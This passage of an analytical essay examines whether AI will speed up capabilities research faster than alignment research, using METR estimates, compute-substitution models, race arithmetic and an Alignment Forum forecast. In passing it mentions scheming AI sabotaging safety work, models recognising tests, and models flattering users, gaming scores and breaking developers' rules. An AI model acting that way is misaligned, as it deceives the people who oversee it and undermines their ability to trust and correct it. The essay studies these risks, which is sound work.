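At 9 per cent, AI makes the company about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without it, but the company still slows down unless it adds people or chips. AI companies have been adding both. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

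METR's doubling doesn't show that Anthropic has passed the threshold, because METR measured the pace of a company whose staff and computers were growing, while the threshold concerns what would happen if they stopped growing. A new tool such as a coding agent could also double the pace once below the threshold, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would keep raising it. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, but a year of scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too little data to distinguish a higher steady pace from a rising one.

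The finding makes the 9 per cent estimate look out of date. Cunningham and colleagues already thought the return was increasing, and Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and now says he was seriously wrong. Knowing how many index points separate one model from the next would help settle the matter. At 15 per cent a point, research productivity doubles after about five points, and at 9 per cent after about eight. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, as the polls suggest, and fewer than five points separated the two, Anthropic would be past the threshold. But the polls are the weakest part of METR's evidence.

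Cunningham and colleagues also describe one way a real acceleration could be smaller than it looks. AI may be improving quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, including optimising algorithms, but not at the wider range of work that people want done. METR's index covers mostly checkable tasks, which METR lists as a reason its estimate may be too high. However, Rodriguez reports that the rise in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much even as AI has begun solving famous open problems, so benchmarks can also understate progress.

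The other possibility is a temporary speedup, in which AI improves only some of the processes that go into training a model and further progress depends on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where they are hard to check, such as designing a new architecture. Chen and colleagues' alignment agents also depended on results being easy to check.

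### Experimental compute as a limit

A company can run a million AI researchers and still have too few chips to test their ideas. How much this shortage limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total research output, however much of the other is added.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used more computing per employee. A large shift in response to a small change in relative prices would imply that the two inputs are good substitutes. On this reasoning, the elasticity is 2.58, and a large supply of AI researchers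 could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully and running them at small scale.

The second model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models of the day. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the leading models use 100 times as much of it, one near-frontier experiment costs ten times more than before. By this measure, companies were spending more on experiments even though experiments had become more expensive. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

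The two models thus disagree on whether software alone could produce a self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, such an acceleration would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, even for human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data are too poor to choose between the models. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu estimated some of the salaries from job advertisements. They had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that assigns 90 per cent of research and development compute to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Different definitions may explain some of the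 difference.

An error in that ratio would not affect the elasticity if the error were the same every year. The assumption that the ratio never changes is a bigger problem, particularly for the second model. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run constant in the data, so the model has to estimate the effect of something that never varies. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

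METR's staff investigated whether a shortage of experimental compute would hold Anthropic back. They saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would significantly limit it in the next 12 months. But their view of these limits changed several times as they learned more, and they aren't confident in it. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

If researchers and experiments could not substitute for each other at all, and experiments were the scarce input, extra AI labour would not have sped up Anthropic's work. METR's estimate of AI's contribution, if roughly right, is evidence against this. It is compatible with an elasticity of substitution somewhat below 1, where extra AI labour helps a good deal at first and then less and less. We also can't infer from the estimate what would happen with far more AI researchers than Anthropic now runs.

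### Returns to research effort

Even if AI systems could do all the research and nothing else limited them, progress might still fade if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Once AI does all the research, greater efficiency also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. If each doubling of research effort produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency (r = 1.5), the workforce also doubles 1.5 times. That produces another 2.25 doublings of efficiency, and the gains keep growing. If r is 0.8, one doubling leads to 0.8, then 0.64, and the acceleration dies out.

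Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill, using historical data from three areas of AI research, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years.

This calculation starts from full automation, whereas Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research in August. It also relies on data from human researchers, whose numbers grew slowly compared with what AI would allow. Cunningham and colleagues report that in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI research could still accelerate, because its product can do the research, but this depends heavily on whether r is above 1. Chan and colleagues say there is substantial uncertainty about its value.

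The condition that no other bottleneck appears is also hard to meet. A leading model can take three months or more to train, so a company could not fit a year's progress into five weeks by training a new model for each advance. It would have to improve an existing model repeatedly after its initial training, or learn to train models much more quickly. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say nobody knows how far either can go. They also cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, however, developers can already train models on problems that a computer generates and checks.

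## Whether equal acceleration leaves alignment where it was

A common reply to the worry that AI assistance will speed up capabilities research is that it will speed up alignment research too. If both go ten times faster, the argument goes, alignment should be no worse off. Simple arithmetic shows when this is true.

### The race condition

Suppose alignment needs A more years of work at the pace researchers kept before AI assistance. Capabilities researchers need C more years at their old pace to build a system that would be dangerous without that work. AI then makes alignment research a times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast. Alignment is ready after A/a years and the dangerous system after C/c years, so alignment comes first only if

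a/c > A/C

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, whichever would have finished first still does. Equal acceleration is therefore reassuring only if alignment is already ahead.

Suppose alignment needs 25 years and the dangerous system needs 5. Alignment has to speed up more than five times as much as capabilities research to come first. If AI makes both fields ten times faster, alignment takes 2.5 years and the dangerous system takes six months. Alignment still takes five times as long, but the gap shrinks from 20 years to 2.

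If AI made capabilities and alignment research both ten times faster, a government halt on capabilities research would have to last two years instead of 20 for alignment to catch up, provided alignment researchers could keep using the AI they had. But without a halt, legislatures and standards bodies would have six months to prepare instead of five years, and AI is unlikely to make these institutions ten times faster.

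The speedups so far don't look equal. METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's capabilities research about 1.7 times as fast, while the alignment experiments suggest a speedup of less than 1.2 times for the hypothetical 50-year field. Those speedups would raise the ratio in this example from 5 to at least 7, although the alignment figure depends on a guess about how much of the field's work the agents can do.

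### Work that does not speed up

Equal speedups no longer cancel out when some of the time can't be shortened. If two of alignment's 25 years are fixed, a tenfold speedup applies only to the other 23, and alignment takes 2 + 2.3 = 4.3 years. If computing power fixes the length of three of the five years of capabilities work, the same speedup means the dangerous system is built in 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 years.

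| What AI makes ten times faster | Alignment ready | Dangerous system built | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 years | 5 years | 5 |
| Everything in both fields | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 5 |
| Everything except 2 alignment years | 4.3 years | 0.5 years | 8.6 |
| Everything except 3 capabilities years | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 0.8 |
| Everything except 2 alignment and 3 capabilities years | 4.3 years | 3.2 years | 1.3 |

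Alignment comes first only in the fourth row. For alignment to come first when both fields speed up by the same factor s, capabilities research must have over (A − C)/(s − 1) more years of incompressible time than alignment research. That margin is 2.2 years for a tenfold speedup and about ten weeks for a hundredfold speedup. Alignment cannot come first if the speedup is five or less, because the margin would have to exceed the five years that capabilities research takes in total. As the speedup grows, alignment's 20 extra years matter less and the order depends more on each field's incompressible time.

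It is unclear whether capabilities or alignment research has more of these waits. Capabilities researchers need chips and have to wait for training runs that last months. But METR's staff saw no evidence that computing power would significantly limit Anthropic in the next year, so three years is probably generous. Alignment researchers wait for people to agree and for long observations of models in use. They also can't calibrate their tools on a model before it exists, so some of their waiting has to come after the capabilities work is done.

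### Research that has to happen in order

In *a note about differential technological development*, Soares makes a related argument to researchers who defend work that advances capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment more. In his simplified example, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across the board, takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

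Suppose AGI is 26 years away. A project that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer would do 90 per cent of the alignment work but make success impossible, because the remaining pieces take 25 years and only 24 would be available. Soares says his real view of the field is more complicated, but that calendar time is a key resource.

Faster reasoning could shorten the 25 years, but extra copies of an AI system could not. In this example, the long pieces must speed up at least 96 per cent as much as capabilities research to finish by the time AGI arrives, since 25/26 is about 0.96. If AGI arrived ten times sooner, in 2.6 years, those pieces would have to go at least 9.6 times faster. Speeding up the 900 person-years of parallel work would not change this requirement.

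The argument depends on how much of alignment research has to happen in order. Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing models divides easily among many people and that theory does not. In the worst case, he suggests, a field needs a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished framework and are young enough to replace it, a pattern he sees in the history of quantum physics. One commenter pointed out that engineering divides more easily than mathematics, and that technology advanced quickly in wartime. Another replied that alignment has not reached the engineering stage, because nobody knows what solving it would involve.

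Commenters also questioned whether alignment has to be finished before AGI arrives. One of them described "alignment escape velocity", in which researchers lack a complete theory but have a craft that works on current models and the next ones. They use each generation of aligned AI to improve the craft before anyone builds the generation after it. Alignment then needs only enough progress for each new model, rather than 25 years of it all at once. Equal acceleration keeps researchers ahead if they can do that work faster than developers build models, but it doesn't help if they can't, because they fall behind at the first generation.

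A different commenter guesses that each doubling of the interval between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence is worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. A tenfold acceleration halves the interval about 3.3 times, so on this guess it would reduce the value of the future by 1.7 to 3.3 per cent even if alignment kept the same relative position. Another reader replied that the interval is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand it.

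### A forecast for ten research areas

This arithmetic depends on a and c, and nobody has measured both in the same way. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, instead considers which areas of AI research will become ten times faster first. It describes a hypothetical bad outcome in which capabilities research becomes ten times faster in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. Developers would then finish the dangerous system within six months of 2030, long before AI began to help much with alignment.

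The author chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means that AI would speed the area up more easily. To do this, he skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area and counted publications. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings and averaged them with his own, giving his own more weight. Each area's final score is a weighted average of its seven ratings.

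| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks) | 7.35 |
| AI control (preventing harm even from a misaligned system) | 5.78 | Training and running models more cheaply | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Generating and choosing training data | 6.22 |
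| Scalable oversight (helping people judge work beyond their own ability) | 4.76 | Training methods used after the initial training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for the initial training | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The two groups' scores overlap. Three of the safety areas score higher than research on initial training, which the author thinks is limited more by computing power than by labour. The scores only rank the areas, so nobody can use 5.21 and 6.45 as a and c in the race condition. The author spent about a week on the forecast and describes his conclusions as highly uncertain.

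Averaging the ratings for each group shows where the difference comes from:

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| More limited by labour than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
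| Little risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of existing papers and code | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

Feedback favours capabilities research and computing power favours safety research, by similar amounts. Removing feedback leaves capabilities barely ahead, at 6.02 to 5.94. Safety research would overtake capabilities if the weight on computing power alone rose from 2.5 to about 5.4. The author says that dropping the sabotage factor would not change his conclusion. Giving all seven factors the same weight would widen the gap to 7.02 against 4.34, so his weights are more favourable to safety research than equal ones.

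People can also change the feedback rating. If safety researchers could judge their results as easily as capabilities researchers do, the averages would be 6.39 and 6.45. The August experiment at Anthropic supports this part of the forecast, because agents made quick progress once people had written benchmarks for each failure.

Readers of the forecast questioned the ratings. One argued that capabilities researchers will soon lose their advantage in feedback. When AI can finish tasks that take hours but not ones that take months, the obvious way to measure an improvement is to run tasks that take months, so researchers have to find faster tests or easier substitutes. The reader made exceptions for research on initial training, which already has a good substitute measure, and research on efficiency, where capability stays the same. If the feedback ratings for the other three capabilities areas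 fell to the safety average, capabilities research would still lead, but by 0.62 points instead of 1.24.

Another reader noted that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. Its five capabilities areas all concern today's language models, and none would cover a change like the invention of the transformer, the design those models share. The author agreed and said the forecast would matter much less if AGI comes from a different kind of system. A third reader suggested adding a factor for work in which quantity matters more than quality. People who study AI control can learn from thousands of mediocre examples of sabotage, but a thousand mediocre ideas for better initial training are of little use. The author agreed that quantity helps with AI control, tests for dangerous capabilities, and data generation.

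In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, a reader gave a reason to expect the feedback gap to last. Developers can eventually judge capabilities by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. Developers can also recover from a failure in capabilities research and try again. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate whatever anyone does. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible, and that laws and norms to slow capabilities research would probably have to play an important part.

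### The case for differential acceleration

If alignment starts behind and will not catch up by itself, people could try to speed it up more than capabilities research. The broader strategy, differential technological development, means slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

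Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean using AI labour to improve humanity's ability to handle the alignment problem. He most fears that AI labour will speed up capabilities research enormously while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Automating alignment research would reduce the need to hold capabilities back, though he thinks restraint would remain extremely important.

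Cotton-Barratt frames the question in terms of a safety tax, the investment developers need to make to stay safe at a given level of capability. The tax rises if AI automates capabilities research faster than safety research, and falls if the reverse happens. He expects it to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks systems about as capable as people have few ways to threaten humanity's existence, and that by the time AI is far more capable, earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of supervising it. In between, AI may have automated some fields far beyond human level but not others, and he thinks capabilities research is more likely to be one of the automated fields because it has better metrics. He isn't very confident of any of this.

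The most detailed proposal is Greenblatt and Julian Stastny's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research. They consider what would happen if developers had to quickly hand nearly all safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems. They want AI to become able to do all safety work earlier relative to when it reaches more dangerous capabilities. Developers could then hand over to weaker systems, which are less likely to scheme and would have more time to work before serious risks arose.

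Under the race condition, the later AI starts to help, the larger the speedup alignment needs relative to capabilities research. Suppose AI helps neither field until capabilities researchers have done four of their five years of work. Alignment has also had four years by then, so it has 21 years of work left while capabilities research has one. Alignment must then go more than 21 times as fast as capabilities research to finish first. If useful AI arrived after two years instead, alignment would have 23 years left and capabilities research three, so alignment would need to go only about 7.7 times as fast.

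Greenblatt and Stastny also expect extra labour, as opposed to extra computing power, to help safety work more than capabilities research. If so, abundant AI labour would by itself favour alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment research speeds up in proportion to labour raised to the power 0.8 and capabilities research to the power 0.4. A hundredfold increase in labour, with no extra chips, would make alignment research 40 times as fast and capabilities research 6.3 times as fast. Solving alignment would then take about seven and a half months, and building the dangerous system would take nine and a half months. With only ten times the labour, alignment research would speed up just 2.5 times as much as capabilities research, which is half the advantage it needs to finish first.

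These exponents are invented, and the evidence for a large difference between the fields is mixed. Whitfill and Wu's two models give conflicting results on whether a shortage of chips limits capabilities research at all. The Alignment Forum ratings support Greenblatt and Stastny on labour. But alignment theory, which gets the highest possible rating for depending on labour instead of computing power, also gets the lowest rating of any area for feedback, 1.4. AI labour would therefore help most in the area where people are least able to judge its quality.

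### Whether the two fields need the same abilities

Differential acceleration is harder if alignment and capabilities research need the same improvements in AI. Today's systems are bad at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliable on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Improving these skills would help alignment researchers, but it would also help capabilities researchers choose what to work on, which Anthropic says is Claude's main weakness in research. Critics of differential acceleration therefore expect that trying to improve these skills for alignment would also bring dangerous AI closer.

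They point to techniques that seemed harmless. Asking a model to think step by step improved its answers to many kinds of questions and helped lead to the reasoning models developers now build. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. A developer who finds a way to make a model better at philosophy may also have found a way to make it better at planning experiments, or a method that a rival can adapt.

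Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. The order in which the fields finish depends on which one gains more. Suppose both fields already move ten times faster than before, and a project then doubles the pace of alignment research and adds 20 per cent to the pace of capabilities research. Alignment takes 1.25 years instead of 2.5, the dangerous system arrives in five months instead of six, and the gap shrinks from two years to ten months. People campaigning for a pause, or building ways to verify one, lose one of their six months. Soares's objection applies if alignment includes work that needs all six months and that AI can't shorten.

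The critics also argue that developers can hand over alignment research only to a system that is good at it and honest about it, and current models still flatter their users and sometimes break their developers' rules. Companies will probably make models better at research anyway, because they want to sell them, so the critics would rather work directly on alignment problems, such as models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. Better conceptual reasoning might even make trust harder to establish, since a model that thinks more carefully about its goals could discover that they differ from its developers'.

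This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but alignment and research ability can't be completely separated. Carlsmith observes that flattery and gaming the score also get in the way of capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to reduce them. He takes some comfort from that, but worries that automated capabilities research might come first and leave too little time before the risks grow.

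If someone greatly improved a narrow skill in a language model, such as philosophical argument, and the method proved useless for other skills, the critics would have less reason to expect spillovers. Some measures in the Alignment Forum forecast carry less risk of spillovers because they don't change the models. Safety researchers could write better benchmarks, prepare detailed research proposals for agents to carry out, and publish records of failed experiments. But the forecast's author concedes that tools built to automate safety research might also speed up capabilities research.

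### How much AI labour goes to alignment

The values of a and c depend both on the two fields and on how companies divide their AI systems' work between them. Redwood Research expresses this division as a tax, which compares the effort needed to keep AI trustworthy with the effort spent on making it more capable. The tax could be negligible if researchers find a general solution early, or it could be ten times the effort that goes into capabilities.

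A tax of 10 per cent would take about 9 per cent of a company's total AI labour, and a tax of 100 per cent would take half. In the invented case, if years stand for equal amounts of labour, alignment needs five times as much labour as capabilities research, so it would need 83 per cent of the total to keep up. With a tenfold tax the share would be 91 per cent. To reach shares like these, a company would have to stop almost all capabilities research for a while.

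A company that leads its rivals can put some of its AI labour into alignment before they catch up. Suppose it is three months ahead of a rival with the same resources, and gives half its AI labour to alignment while the rival gives none. The company's capabilities research runs at half speed, so the rival catches up in six months. By then the company has done as much alignment work as its whole AI workforce could do in three months. If it gives alignment only a quarter, the rival takes a year to catch up, and the total is the same. Whatever share the company chooses, the alignment work it can do before losing its lead equals what its whole AI workforce could do in a period as long as the lead.

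Research labour has diminishing returns, so moving some of it to alignment slows capabilities research less than proportionally. As Epoch AI points out, two teams doing the same research produce little more than one. If research speed grew with the square root of labour, a company that moved half its AI labour to alignment would still do capabilities research at 71 per cent of its full speed. The rival would need about ten months to catch up, and in that time the company would make as much progress on alignment as its whole workforce could in seven months.

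Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that AI systems might need very little lead. They tentatively put the chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, above 90 per cent if the systems that developers first hand over to are good enough. They also expect such systems to gain more time, for example by working with rival countries or publishing better safety methods. But the estimate assumes that the systems are not scheming and already do alignment work well, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. It is therefore little help in working out how much AI labour alignment needs before that point.

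The Alignment Forum forecast proposes that companies commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research, but leaves the percentage blank. It also suggests that a company could use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made research ten times faster, that month would be worth ten months of alignment work at the old pace. In the invented case, alignment is 20 years behind at the old pace, so a company would need to do this with 24 generations of models to close the gap, or give alignment much longer with each one.
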